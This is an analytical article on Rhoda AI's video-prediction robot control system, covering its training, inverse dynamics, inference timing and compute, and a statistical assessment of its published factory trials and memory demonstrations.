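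Song and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Diffusion Forcing, compared it with two kinds of training on clean history. Their Diffusion Forcing model scored 4.3 in the comparison described above. A model trained with a fixed number of clean frames scored 4.8, and one trained with a random selection of clean frames scored 6.4. They suspect the last one did badly because only the frames it had to generate counted towards the loss, which wasted the rest. Context Amortization keeps the history clean without this waste, so the result isn't evidence against it. Short clean histories also occur by chance in 16-frame clips (if each frame has a 10% chance of being clean, three in a row will be clean about once in a thousand times), so the test doesn't show what happens with 200 frames.

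Chen and colleagues' experiments challenge Rhoda's choice more directly, because they compared Diffusion Forcing with teacher forcing. The researchers trained models on video from Minecraft and a maze-like 3D environment, then had the models continue it. The teacher-forced model soon broke down, while the Diffusion Forcing model stayed stable for 1,000 frames, far longer than its training clips. This was partly because the researchers labelled the model's own output as slightly noisy, which made it rely on that output a little less.

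The researchers also taught a robot arm to swap an apple and an orange using a third slot, which requires remembering where each fruit started. The Diffusion Forcing model succeeded 80% of the time. When the researchers added visual distractions or covered the camera, it still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 48% for a model that had to treat the disturbed images as correct. This matters for Rhoda because factory cameras get dirty and workers walk in front of them.

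The Minecraft result matters less because Rhoda's system runs in a closed loop. Real camera frames soon replace the predicted ones as context, so mistakes have little time to build up. They can still build up within a single prediction, or when Rhoda's engineers inspect what the model would do by letting it keep predicting without a robot.

Clean history can cause another problem, according to *In-Context Forcing* (2026). Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a model can reduce its training error by copying details from the previous frame instead of predicting what should change. The paper's remedy is to add more noise to the recent frames during the early denoising steps. Copying would be a serious fault in a robot, because a model that repeats the last frame predicts that the arm will stay still. But *Compression Forcing* notes that guiding a model with noised history preserves broad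 shapes and filters out fine detail, and argues that this suits general video better than predicting how a scene will change. For a robot, the lost detail could include the thin gap between a flap and a gripper.

Context Amortization therefore looks well suited to a robot with a clear and constant view of its work. Diffusion Forcing has stronger published evidence that it works when cameras are blocked and when a model generates long videos on its own. But Chen and colleagues used a small recurrent network and did not test their method on internet-scale data, so their comparison may not apply to a model like Rhoda's.

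### What Rhoda trained it on

Rhoda's figure of hundreds of millions of videos is compatible with the hundreds of years of footage given in RoboPapers' *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* if the videos are short. At ten seconds each, 300 million clips would last

$$\frac{300{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \text{ s}}{31{,}600{,}000 \text{ s per year}} \approx 95 \text{ years}$$

and at just over 20 seconds each they would last 200 years. If they were whole videos with an average length of five minutes, the total would be more than 2,800 years. So Rhoda's "videos" are probably short clips cut from longer ones, and TBPN Digest does use the word "clips" in its summary of Singh's interview.

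Many of the clips have nothing to do with handling objects. Singh gave the example of waves on a beach, according to TBPN Digest. His theory is that even such footage teaches the model general physics. That is plausible for gravity or for how objects block one another from view. Waves would teach a model much less about how cardboard creases. Rhoda hasn't said what share of the footage shows hands or tools at work.

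It also hasn't disclosed the model's size, the computing power used to train it, or the sources and licences of the videos. SiliconANGLE describes the footage as publicly available internet videos, which may still be under copyright. A manufacturer that licensed FutureVision couldn't tell from public information whether Rhoda had permission to train on the videos. Without knowing the model's size and the computing power used, outsiders also can't tell how much of its performance comes from Context Amortization and how much from scale.

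### Post-training on robot recordings

Post-training switches to recordings of the robot but keeps the same objective. The model receives the frames so far and learns to denoise the next ones. According to the company's technical post, the model also receives proprioception (the robot's sense of its own position) and other signals, such as a written instruction.

At this stage, Rhoda's video model still produces video, and a separate inverse dynamics model produces the motor commands. Because the video model doesn't have to learn a new kind of output, as a VLA does, it should keep more of what it learned from the web.

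A web video could continue in many ways, and the model only has to generate a likely one. In the robot recordings, however, a person is steering the arms through the task, so the likely next frame usually shows the next correct step. A prediction that the gripper will close on the flap therefore also serves as an instruction to close it. The same training would teach the model to repeat an operator's habitual mistakes, so the quality of the recordings matters as much as their number.

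## How predicted video becomes robot movement

After post-training, the video model can generate a short clip of a task going well. The robot still needs motor commands, and it needs new ones before the old ones run out.

### One pass through the loop

In the cardboard box example, one of the two arms has gripped a flap. The cameras record the flap, sensors measure the angles of the arm's joints, and the computer adds both to the context. The video model then generates a clip in which the gripper rises and the flap bends up with it. The clip lasts about half a second, according to the figure Wooten gave Koetsier. The inverse dynamics model infers which arm movements would produce the motion in the clip, and the arm carries them out. By then the cameras have recorded new frames, which the computer puts into the context in place of the generated ones before starting again.

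Suppose each clip places the flap 2 mm too high. If the model continued from its own predicted frames, the errors would add up to 2 cm after ten clips, or five seconds. With real frames in the context, each clip starts from the flap's actual position, so the error stays near 2 mm. Real frames also let the model correct for the arm's errors, such as a joint that stops slightly short.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the same replacement in DreamZero, an Nvidia model that generates video and actions together. According to the paper, this eliminates the compounding errors of video generation. The replacement can't undo a physical mistake, though. If the gripper tears the flap, the next real frame shows a torn flap, and the model must have learned how to respond.

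The computer doesn't encode the earlier frames again on every pass, because a causal model can keep its results for them in a key-value cache. For each patch of each frame, an attention layer computes two lists of numbers: a key, which is used for matching, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. A patch of a new frame has a query $q$ and collects information from the earlier patches as

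$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $K$ and $V$ stack the earlier keys and values and $d$ is the length of a key. With the keys and values of 200 frames in the cache, the network encodes one new frame instead of 201. It still has to compare that frame with every stored key, so a long history isn't free.

### Splitting the video from the action

Write $x_{\le t}$ for the frames so far, $x_{t+1:t+H}$ for the next $H$ frames and $a$ for the robot's actions over that stretch. Leaving out joint readings and instructions, the method amounts to

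$$p(x_{t+1:t+H},\, a \mid x_{\le t}) = \underbrace{p(x_{t+1:t+H} \mid x_{\le t})}_{\text{video model}} \;\underbrace{p(a \mid x_{\le t+H})}_{\text{inverse dynamics model}}$$

This split follows from the product rule of probability, so it holds for any robot. The first factor contains no actions, so it can be trained on web video, and only the second needs recordings with motor commands. Ye and colleagues write down the same split but, unlike Rhoda, train one network on both factors because they expect this to make the actions match the video more closely.

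The second part, inverse dynamics, is easier. *mimic-video* calls it a "far simpler, unimodal and non-causal problem". Unimodal means that there is one main answer. Given only the current picture, the robot could reasonably lift the flap with either gripper, but once the video shows the left gripper rising by 3 cm, the action is nearly settled. Non-causal means that the model can use pictures from after the movement as well as before it, so its task is closer to measuring a movement than forecasting one.

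This allows very plain training. *EVA* (2026), a method for making generated robot video easier to execute, trains its inverse dynamics model to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left\| f(x_{t-k:t+k}) - q_t \right\|^2\right]$$

where $q_t$ is the recorded joint command and $f$ estimates it from the $k$ frames on either side. Squared error, which would blur a directly predicted picture, does little harm here, because there are rarely two good answers to average. Frames on both sides do help: the model in *VeriTouch* (2026) works through overlapping 17-frame clips and gives the most weight to its estimates near the middle of each.

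Predicted video can still leave the arm's movement ambiguous. Wooten says that Rhoda uses an industrial arm with seven joints. Such an arm can hold its gripper in the same place with its elbow in different positions, so a camera that shows only the gripper can't show which elbow position is right. In *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider the current and next frames insufficient for accurate actions, so they also use earlier frames and the robot's earlier actions.

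### Training on random movement

According to Rhoda's technical post, about ten hours of data for each type of robot can be enough for the inverse dynamics model, and random motions will serve. (The "ten hours of teleoperation data" in Rhoda AI's press release is a different figure, for learning a new task.)

Ten hours is more than it sounds. At 30 frames a second it contains

$$10 \times 3{,}600 \times 30 = 1{,}080{,}000$$

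examples of a command and its visible result, although neighbouring ones are very similar. The arm's purpose doesn't matter, because the model only has to learn which commands go with which changes in the picture. A failed attempt to open a box is a poor example for the video model, but it is as useful as a successful one for inverse dynamics. Random motions don't need a skilled operator either, and they can include positions that a careful operator would avoid.

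*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) shows how a model can learn from such data. The paper describes VERA, a system that separates video from action as Rhoda's does, and it cites Rhoda's work as a concurrent industrial example. For every pixel $p$, VERA's inverse dynamics model estimates a small matrix $J$, called a Jacobian, that relates a change in the robot's commands to the movement of that pixel:

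$$\delta p = J(p, x)\,\delta a$$

Say that turning one joint by 1° moves the gripper 4 pixels to the right. If the generated video shows the gripper moving 12 pixels to the right, the joint should turn by 3°. Several joints can move the same part of the picture, so VERA looks for the commands that best explain the motion of all the pixels together:

$$\widehat{\delta a} = \arg\min_{\delta a} \sum_p \left\| J(p,x)\,\delta a - v(p) \right\|^2 + \lambda \left\|\delta a\right\|^2$$

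Here $v(p)$ is the pixel's motion in the video, and the last term discourages needlessly large commands. Random movement suits this method because the joints move in many combinations.

Other published work makes Rhoda's ten hours plausible. In *Visual Cue Guided Video Planning for Generalizable Robot Navigation*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about two hours of data for each of two robots, one on wheels and one on four legs. Those robots take only two or three commands, for speed and turning, whereas two seven-joint arms with grippers need sixteen.

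However, VERA's results show that the translation can still be the weak point. When the researchers kept the video model fixed and used a standard network that outputs actions directly, a simulated 16-joint hand never turned a cube as required, and a simulated arm failed at every task. With the Jacobian method, the hand succeeded 70% of the time and the arm 94%. On a real arm given basic instructions, VERA succeeded 60% of the time and DreamZero 90%. In VERA's failures, the generated video generally showed the task completed, but the arm didn't reproduce it accurately. Most of DreamZero's failures came from the video, which the robot followed faithfully. This is some evidence for training video and action together when precision matters most.

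The real-arm test also doesn't show that random motion is enough, because VERA's model for that arm learned from DROID, a large public collection of recordings of robots performing tasks. Random motion in empty air would teach a model little about an arm carrying a heavy box, which may respond differently to the same command. Force is also hard to judge from images, since pressing a blade harder against the tape barely changes the picture. The VERA paper lists both force and barely visible movements as limitations.

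A robot may be unable to carry out even a correct translation of the video, because generated video can imply motion that is jerky or faster than the robot's joints allow. Without running the robot, *EVA* converts generated clips into commands, penalises those that are jerky or exceed the robot's limits, and trains the video model to avoid them.

### Leapfrog Inference

Generating video takes time, and the simplest solution is for the robot to stop and wait. According to Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), robots running the π0 and π0.5 models did this, pausing after each batch of actions while the model computed the next. The pauses slowed the robots down and did not appear in the training recordings.

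Rhoda's alternative, Leapfrog Inference, generates the next prediction while the arm carries out the current one. Each prediction has to last longer than the delay before the next one arrives, or the arm will run out of commands.

The arm also keeps moving during that delay. If the gripper is rising at 10 cm per second and the next prediction takes 0.35 seconds to arrive, the gripper will be 3.5 cm higher than it was in the latest picture. A prediction that started from the old position would jerk it back down. Rhoda conditions each prediction on the action already under way, so the new motion begins where the current one will have taken the arm.

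Physical Intelligence had published a similar technique for VLAs nine months before Rhoda's launch. It fixes the actions that the robot will have carried out before the new batch is ready, and has the model fill in the rest, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. Across six tasks, the robots worked just as fast when the researchers added 200 milliseconds of delay, while robots that stopped and waited slowed down considerably. Averaging the old and new commands didn't work at all with an extra 100 milliseconds of delay, probably because if one plan goes left around an obstacle and the other goes right, their average goes straight into it.

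Physical Intelligence's robots could also strike a match and plug in an Ethernet cable despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds. Wooten's figures imply a similar delay for Rhoda, so overlapping prediction and movement is workable with a delay of this length.

Li and colleagues first left the generated clip of the current movement in the context while their model predicted the next clip. The model tended to continue its own smooth video regardless of the last real frame, so the robot drifted off course. They fixed this by having the model start from the latest real frame and the current action, generate how the scene should look when that action ends, and predict onward from there. Rhoda's conditioning on the current action may prevent the same problem, but only if recent camera frames still influence the prediction enough.

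### How quickly the robot can react

Wooten gave Koetsier enough figures for a rough timeline. Rhoda predicts half a second of video and generates it at twice real time, which takes 250 milliseconds. He allows another 100 milliseconds to get the prediction to the robot and process it. The margin is

$$500 - (250 + 100) = 150 \text{ ms}$$

The table below assumes that the cameras supply a new picture as soon as each clip arrives and that each clip provides half a second of new motion from that moment.

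| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The cameras take picture A, and the model starts generating clip A |
| 250 ms | Clip A is complete |
| 350 ms | Clip A reaches the robot, which begins to follow it; the cameras take picture B, and the model starts on clip B |
| 600 ms | Clip B is complete |
| 700 ms | Clip B reaches the robot, which switches to it |
| 850 ms | Clip A would have run out |

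Suppose the flap tears just after picture A, so clip A still shows it whole. The tear first appears in picture B, at 350 milliseconds, and first affects the arm's movement at 700 milliseconds. The longest reaction delay is therefore about 0.7 seconds, during which a conveyor running at half a metre per second would carry a box 35 cm. If the flap tears just before a picture, the delay is about 0.35 seconds. The average is a little over half a second.

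This example uses round figures from an interview, not measurements of Rhoda's robots. Wooten's 100 milliseconds may not include the time needed to send the camera pictures to a remote computer, which would reduce the margin. The half second might also start when the cameras take the picture rather than when the clip arrives. Only 150 milliseconds of the clip would then be left on arrival, so the system would have to start a new clip every 150 milliseconds and often generate two at once. This would cut the longest reaction delay to half a second but require more computing power.

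On the table's assumptions, a clip of length $H$ with delivery time $N$ gives a margin of $H/2 - N$ and a longest reaction delay of $H + 2N$. Doubling the clip to one second would raise the margin to 400 milliseconds, but the robot could take up to 1.2 seconds to react. With 200-millisecond clips, it would react within 400 milliseconds but have no margin. VERA's developers describe a similar trade-off, in which carrying out more of each prediction makes motion smoother but increases drift. They carried out only the first of four predicted steps before predicting again.

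The timeline also helps settle how often Rhoda's loop repeats. A 350-millisecond cycle repeats about three times a second, which fits the press release and Wooten's "multiple times per second", but not the dozens of times Sriram reports. At 24 cycles a second, a new cycle would start every 42 milliseconds, less than half the time Wooten allows for delivery and processing alone. To keep up, Rhoda would have to generate about six overlapping clips at once.

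The Reuters figure therefore probably describes the faster stage, which controls the motors. DreamZero makes about seven predictions a second, but its two-armed robot receives 30 commands a second because each prediction contains a series of commands. Rhoda's robots probably make a new prediction a few times a second and adjust their motors dozens of times a second or more. Sriram's article appears to have treated the two rates as one.

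### In the cloud or on the robot

Because the robot always has some planned motion left to carry out, the video model doesn't have to run on board. Wooten says Rhoda has versions that run locally and others that run in the cloud, while the fast control stays on the robot. In *Where Does a Robot Think*, Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026) expect many robots to divide the work this way. They argue that a planning model that updates a few times a second can tolerate the delay of a wireless network, but a control loop that runs hundreds of times a second can't.

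Video models strengthen the case for remote computing because they need so much computing power. On a single graphics processor, an unoptimised DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of motion. Ye and colleagues cut this to 150 milliseconds, partly by reducing the number of denoising steps from 16 to one, but they needed two of Nvidia's GB200 data-centre processors. Chiam and colleagues estimate that Jetson Thor, Nvidia's best computer for use inside robots, would run the same model less than once a second.

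Lee and colleagues ran a smaller video model entirely on a Jetson Thor, at a resolution of only 192 by 128 pixels. It took about four seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of video. Rhoda's model takes about a fifth as long per second of video, but people outside the company can't tell how much of the difference comes from better engineering because they don't know the model's size or what hardware it runs on.

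Power is another constraint. Chiam and colleagues estimate that one data-centre processor draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and that a humanoid's battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours, so the processor alone would drain the battery in roughly an hour and a half. The fixed industrial arms that Rhoda started with can use mains power and a computer in the same building, so this constraint will matter mainly for the mobile robot the company plans.

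Several robots can share a remote processor if each prediction covers enough time. In a test by Chiam and colleagues, one Nvidia B300 served seven robots running DreamZero, with each prediction supplying 1.6 seconds of motion. The test assumed a network delay of 10 milliseconds and didn't measure how well the robots would do their tasks. Rhoda's predictions cover only half a second, so far fewer robots could share a processor. If generating each clip occupies the hardware for 250 milliseconds, two robots taking turns would use all of its time, leaving no margin. Rhoda might therefore need separate hardware for each robot, which would raise the cost of every installation.

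On the same assumptions, a robot that lost its connection would have at most half a second of motion left. Chiam and colleagues say that robots using remote models need simple fallback controls for when this happens, and timers that detect lost connections and reject late commands.

### Steering the video with words

In the loop described so far, the video model continues whatever task its context suggests. If there are two boxes on the table, an operator may want to choose which one the robot opens. Wooten told Koetsier that Rhoda would "likely" do this with text-conditioned video generation. The instruction $c$ becomes another input to the video model:

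$$p(x_{t+1:t+H} \mid x_{\le t},\, c)$$

The instruction "Open the small box" makes the video model more likely to predict the gripper approaching the small box. The inverse dynamics model doesn't need the instruction, because the predicted video already shows which box the gripper approaches.

Li and colleagues' system, LingBot-VA, shows one way to do this. A language model converts the instruction into numbers, and the attention layers combine these with the video. During training, the researchers leave out the text 10% of the time, so that the network also learns to predict without it. At each denoising step, the computer can then run the network both ways and exaggerate the difference:

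$$v = v_{\text{without}} + w\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

With $w = 1$ this is the ordinary prediction with text. Li and colleagues set $w$ to 5 for video, which pushes the clip strongly towards the instruction. However, the method requires two runs of the network at every step. Ye and colleagues put the two runs on separate processors, which cut the time per step by 47%. If Rhoda used the same method, it would also need the extra time or hardware.

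VERA provides some evidence that text can steer a video model paired with a separate inverse dynamics model. Its developers gave robots indirect instructions, such as pushing the button that matched a wrench's colour. DreamZero and π0.5 often chose the wrong object, while VERA chose the right one and did substantially better overall. The developers think that training a video model to output actions weakens its visual reasoning, which would favour Rhoda's design. But VERA started from a video generator that could already follow written prompts, so Rhoda's model may not follow instructions as well.

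Wooten also describes a slower way to use the model for problems such as assembling a set of parts. The computer would feed each predicted clip back into the model as context, generate several possible sequences and choose one that solves the problem. Each 30-second sequence would consist of 60 clips and take 15 seconds to generate at twice real-time speed. The model would receive no real frames in the meantime to correct its errors, so the robot would still have to return to the ordinary loop to carry out the plan.

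## Two customer trials: unpacking bearings and breaking down containers

Rhoda has published long runs of its system doing two industrial jobs. One is an uncut video of a two-armed robot unpacking boxes of bearings for an hour and a half. In the other, it breaks down heavy containers for 160 minutes. Rhoda trained the system on 11 hours of recordings for the bearings and 17 hours for the containers.

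Rhoda says in its technical post that its models perform complex tasks "reliably" after about ten hours of robot data. These runs are the best public evidence for that claim, and they are longer than most robot demonstrations. Robotics companies usually show short, heavily edited clips, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report on what robots could do shortly before Rhoda's launch.

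### Unpacking bearings

Each box of bearings weighs 10 kg. The robot opens it, empties the bearings into a tote (a reusable bin for moving parts around a factory) and sorts the packaging. Warehouse workers call this kind of transfer decanting. Oitzman posted a "decanting video" with *Why traditional robotics data collection is obsolete and what replaces it* (2026), a podcast interview with Chan, and it probably shows the same job.

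Many robots can't handle a 10 kg load. Wooten told Koetsier that a surprising number on the market can carry only about 3 kg, and that a maker who advertises 10 kg may mean a brief peak rather than a load the robot can keep lifting. Rhoda used industrial arms for its proofs of concept partly because they can carry the weight.

The load also changes as the robot works. When it tips the box, the bearings slide to one end and pull that end down, and soon most of the weight is gone. A closed box looks much the same whether it is full or half full, so the camera images provide little indication of how much force the arms will need. The packaging is also hard to handle because cardboard bends and tears, and no two opened boxes look quite alike.

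Some mistakes wouldn't stop the robot. If a bearing is left under a flap, it goes out with the cardboard, and the robot starts on the next box. A viewer who counted only the times a person stepped in would miss this.

Wooten seems to have had this job in mind when he told Koetsier that Rhoda's model could learn a task like "unpackaging something and recycling all the materials" from eight to ten hours of data. That is slightly less than the 11 hours Rhoda reports for the bearings. RoboPapers gives a more cautious figure, "as little as 20 hours", which would cover both jobs. At two minutes per recorded example, 11 hours would hold 330 examples. The real number is probably lower, since people steering robots remotely tend to be slow.

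### Breaking down containers

The containers weigh about 50 pounds (23 kg), more than twice as much as a box of bearings. Singh wants Rhoda's own robot to lift a similar weight, 25 kg, throughout a working day, according to TBPN Digest. Breaking down a container usually means folding it or taking it apart so that it needs less room in storage or on the way back to a supplier.

A robot can't afford to lose its grip on something this heavy. On the timings Wooten gave, new camera pictures take at least 0.35 seconds to affect the arm's movement. In that time, a falling object drops

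$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 9.8 \times 0.35^2 \approx 0.6 \text{ m}$$

so a container that slips from waist height would be more than halfway to the floor before the video model could respond. The robot has to hold it well enough in the first place.

Debris is the main irregularity in this job. One container might be clean, while the next has a strip of plastic in a corner and a piece of broken wood under it. An engineer can't write a fixed script for this, because the number of steps depends on what is inside. The robot also has to recognise when it has finished clearing the container, because folding it too early may trap debris that keeps the sides from closing flat.

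Both jobs are hard partly because they have so many steps. Suppose a cycle, meaning one complete box or container, takes ten steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance of a clean cycle is then

$$0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$$

so a robot that looks nearly perfect at each step would still fail on one box in ten. Closed-loop control helps, because a robot that sees it has missed a flap can try again. If each attempt works 90% of the time and the robot can make three, it fails only once in a thousand times, provided that one miss doesn't make the next more likely. But a retry takes time, and it can't mend a torn flap or a dented bearing.

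### The two-minute evaluation

Rhoda AI also says in its launch press release that, in a "high-volume manufacturing evaluation", its system completed a "component-processing workflow" in under two minutes per cycle without human intervention and beat the customer's targets.

The workflow may well have been the bearing job. Bearings are components, and a factory that uses them by the boxful is probably making something in large numbers. Breaking down containers fits the description less well. The automotive tests that SiliconANGLE reported would also be consistent with the bearing job, since cars contain many bearings. However, Rhoda hasn't said that the evaluation involved either of its published jobs, and the automotive tests could have involved something else.

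Rhoda didn't name the customer, the targets or the number of cycles, which makes the result harder to interpret. Beating a target of 90 seconds would mean much more than beating one of five minutes, and nothing in the press release rules out a generous time limit or a demanding success rate. "Under two minutes" could be the average or the slowest cycle. If it is an average, a few boxes might have taken five minutes each, which would matter on a line where delays hold up the next station.

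Jens Wiese of Leitmotif, one of Rhoda's investors, says in the same press release that with highly variable tasks "the real challenge isn't solving it once" but delivering consistent output under production conditions. That is a good standard for these trials, but applying it requires some idea of how often the robot would fail if it kept running.

### How much a clean run proves

Suppose the bearing job also takes two minutes per box and the robot needed no help during the 90 minutes. It would have completed 45 clean cycles and moved 450 kg of bearings. If the robot fails on a fraction $p$ of boxes, its chance of completing $n$ in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

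$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, called the rule of three, gives 3/45, or 6.7%, for 45 cycles (the exact answer is 6.4%). A robot with a higher failure rate than this would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 45 cycles without a failure.

A failure rate of 6.7% would be far too high for a factory. A station running 24 hours a day at two minutes per box does 720 cycles, so someone would have to help the robot about 48 times a day. Even at 1%, it would need help about seven times a day. The table shows how easily robots of different quality could produce the same video.

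| Failure rate per box | Interventions in 720 cycles | Chance of 45 clean cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 96% |
| 1% | 7 | 64% |
| 2% | 14 | 40% |
| 5% | 36 | 10% |
| 10% | 72 | 1% |

The run is good evidence against a failure rate of 10%, but it can hardly distinguish a robot that needs help less than once a day from one that needs it seven times a day. Evidence against 10% is still useful. Rivière and Denain put the average reliability of Physical Intelligence's robots at about 52% on difficult household challenges, such as unlocking a door with a key. The comparison is loose because those tasks demand more precision than emptying a box, but a robot that failed half the time would have no realistic chance of getting through 45 boxes.

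The figure of 45 is an assumption, since it borrows the two-minute cycle from an evaluation that may have involved another job. Anyone can check it by counting the boxes in the uncut video. Fortunately, the number of interventions per day hardly depends on it. If each box took four minutes, the run would hold about half as many cycles and the upper bound on the failure rate would double, but the station would also do half as many cycles in a day. The two changes cancel out. For a clean run of $T$ hours, the bound is simply

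$$\frac{3}{T} \text{ interventions per hour}$$

which gives two an hour, or 48 a day, for the bearings. For the containers, 160 minutes without help would give a bound of 27 a day, however long each container took. Rhoda can't combine the two runs into a longer one, because they involve different tasks and different training data.

By the same rule, the number of cycles in the manufacturing evaluation matters. Ten cycles without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, while a thousand would lower that limit to 0.3%.

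All these calculations assume that each cycle is independent, which is unlikely. Boxes from one pallet tend to have similar tape, damage and lighting, so the robot may do well on all 45 and then struggle with the next delivery. If the 45 boxes were only as informative as 15 independent ones, the bound would rise from 6.7% to 20%.

Rare problems make this worse. If one box in 200 had a fault the robot couldn't handle, such as a split base, a 45-box run would have only a 20% chance of including one, but a station processing 720 boxes a day would get three or four. The training recordings might contain one or two examples, or none.

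The calculations also assume that Rhoda didn't choose the run because it went well, though it would have an obvious reason to publish its best one. A robot that fails on 5% of boxes will get through 90 minutes without a failure about one time in ten, so a company that films ten such runs has a 65% chance of getting at least one clean one. Viewers of an uncut video know that no failure was removed from the middle, but not how many other runs were filmed. Rhoda could address this by announcing the start and length of a run in advance, or by reporting every run it made over a given period.

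### What a buyer would still need

A buyer would first want to know the success rate over many shifts. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of cycles fail, Rhoda would need about 300 cycles in a row without a failure, or ten hours at two minutes each. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such cycles, or 100 hours. Rivière and Denain, who interviewed roboticists, put the reliability of robots already working in warehouses at over 99% and possibly 99.9%, though those robots mostly do simpler jobs, such as moving an item from one bin to another.

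Other companies have reported runs on this scale. AGIBOT's G2 robot worked for 140 continuous hours on a production line at Longcheer Technology, an electronics manufacturer, with a success rate of 99.9%, according to IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*. Three of Figure's robots sorted packages for 200 hours on a live stream, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. It is harder for a company to show only favorable footage in a live stream than in a finished video. However, the claim of "200 hours without failures" refers to the hardware, not to how many packages the robots handled wrongly.

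In a trial at Ford's Innovation Centre in Germany, Humanoid's wheeled robot worked for a full hour without interruption and achieved 97% reliability at picking up and placing objects, according to Manufacturing Magazine (2026). A robot that drops a part can carry on with the next one, so running without interruption doesn't mean making no errors. Rhoda's phrase "without human intervention" could likewise describe a robot that never stopped but occasionally left a bearing in the cardboard. At 97% reliability, a station doing 720 cycles a day would get about 22 of them wrong.

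Because Ford is named, prospective customers can also ask it about the robot. They can ask BMW about Figure's. Figure reported an 84-second cycle and placement accuracy above 99% per shift at a BMW plant, according to Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*. These examples show that a developer can publish a cycle time, an accuracy figure and a customer's name together, but they are the developers' own results on different tasks, so they don't show that either robot is better than Rhoda's.

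The buyer would also need to know how fast a person does the same job. Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, though they can partly make up for this by working 20 hours a day. If a worker can empty a box and sort its packaging in 40 seconds, a robot that takes two minutes is three times slower. It would empty 600 boxes in 20 hours, while the worker would empty 720 in an eight-hour shift without breaks. If the worker needs 90 seconds, they would empty 320 boxes, and the robot would empty nearly twice as many. Rhoda hasn't published this comparison, which could change the business case more than a small improvement in reliability would.

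The time lost to a failure depends on how long recovery takes. With seven interventions a day, the station would lose seven minutes if a nearby worker could fix each problem in one minute. If the robot had to wait 15 minutes for a technician each time, it would lose an hour and three-quarters, or about 52 boxes. A robot that calls for help promptly is worth more than one with the same failure rate that keeps retrying until someone notices. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse robot that Rivière and Denain describe, requests human help when it meets an item it can't handle.

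Damage needs to be counted separately, because the robot could finish every cycle on time and still send damaged bearings down the line, where they would cost far more to find than a jammed box. A knock can dent a bearing's finely finished surfaces without leaving a mark that a camera would see, and dirt or cardboard dust can shorten its life. To measure this, the customer would have to inspect the bearings afterwards and compare them with ones a person had unpacked.

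Rhoda doesn't appear to have published results from a longer customer trial since the launch. In his interview with Koetsier, Wooten still described the company's customer work as "proofs of concept", although he expected to ship systems for production use in 2026.

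## Demonstrations of memory and of learning from one example

A robot unpacking bearings can usually tell from its current camera view what to do next, such as opening a sealed box or clearing away an empty one. In other jobs, some moments look alike but call for different actions, and a robot that uses only its latest camera frames can lose its place. Rhoda says in its March 2026 technical post that VLAs often have a context of only a few frames, while its own model has a context of hundreds. It published two demonstrations of what the extra memory allows, and two more in which the robot imitates a person after a single video.

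### When two moments look the same

Say a robot spreads a returned shirt on a table, turns it over and back to inspect both sides, and then folds it. Just before the inspection, the cameras show a shirt lying flat. Just afterwards they show the same thing. If the policy receives only the current picture, then

$$o_s = o_t \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(A \mid o_s) = \pi(A \mid o_t)$$

so it has to treat both moments alike, although the first calls for inspecting and the second for folding. More recordings of the same kind won't help, because the missing information isn't in the picture.

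If the two moments are equally common in the recordings, the policy will learn to inspect half the time and fold the other half. It faces the same choice again after each inspection, so although it would inspect each shirt once on average, half the shirts would get no inspection, a quarter would get one and a quarter would get two or more. A policy that always took the more common action would be worse still, because it would either skip every inspection or never stop inspecting.

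A longer history removes the ambiguity if it includes the inspection. How much time it covers depends on how often the system stores a frame. At 30 frames a second, eight frames cover about a quarter of a second and 300 frames cover ten seconds. At three frames a second, 300 frames would cover 100 seconds. "Hundreds of frames" could therefore mean several seconds of memory or a few minutes.

### Processing returned clothes

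Rhoda's main test of memory is a returns job in which the robot unpacks, inspects, folds and repackages clothes, then puts them in a bin. Rhoda compared a version of its model with eight frames of context to one with hundreds. The eight-frame version repeated steps it had already finished, while the long-context version completed the job.

The version with the short context repeated a step it had already finished, which suggests that it could do each step but had no record of having done it. A robot that was bad at handling cloth would instead drop sleeves or make crooked folds. If the two versions were otherwise trained the same way, the comparison isolates the effect of context length.

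But Rhoda does not report the number of garments or a success rate for either version, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The comparison also includes no history length between eight frames and hundreds. A history of 40 frames might have been enough, which would matter to a customer because longer histories take more computing power.

A factory could also solve this problem more cheaply with a program that counts the steps, or by having the robot move each inspected shirt to the other side of the table so that the picture shows what has been done. Long visual memory is more valuable when people interrupt the work. If someone swaps the shirt for another halfway through, a step counter will be wrong, but the video will show the swap.

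A context of eight frames reasonably represented many VLAs in March 2026, but it is less representative of later models. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published that August, describes a robot model with 30 seconds of video memory, so a long context alone no longer distinguishes Rhoda.

### The shell game

A robot handling clothes can see roughly how far along it is from an open bag or a half-folded sleeve, so it can sometimes do without memory. In the shell game, someone hides an object under one of several identical cups and shuffles them, and the player has to pick the right cup. The cups give no such clues, so Rhoda's robot has to track the hidden object through several swaps.

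Remembering where the object started isn't enough. If $\ell_n$ is its position after $n$ swaps and $\sigma_n$ is the latest swap, then

$$\ell_n = \sigma_n(\ell_{n-1})$$

and a mistake about any swap can carry through to the end. Suppose the object starts on the left. The first swap exchanges left and middle, and the second exchanges middle and right, so the object finishes on the right. A model that missed the first swap would still place it on the left, and the second swap would do nothing to correct that. The context also has to include the moment of hiding. Once that frame is gone, the remaining video shows only identical cups moving around, and the robot can do no better than guess.

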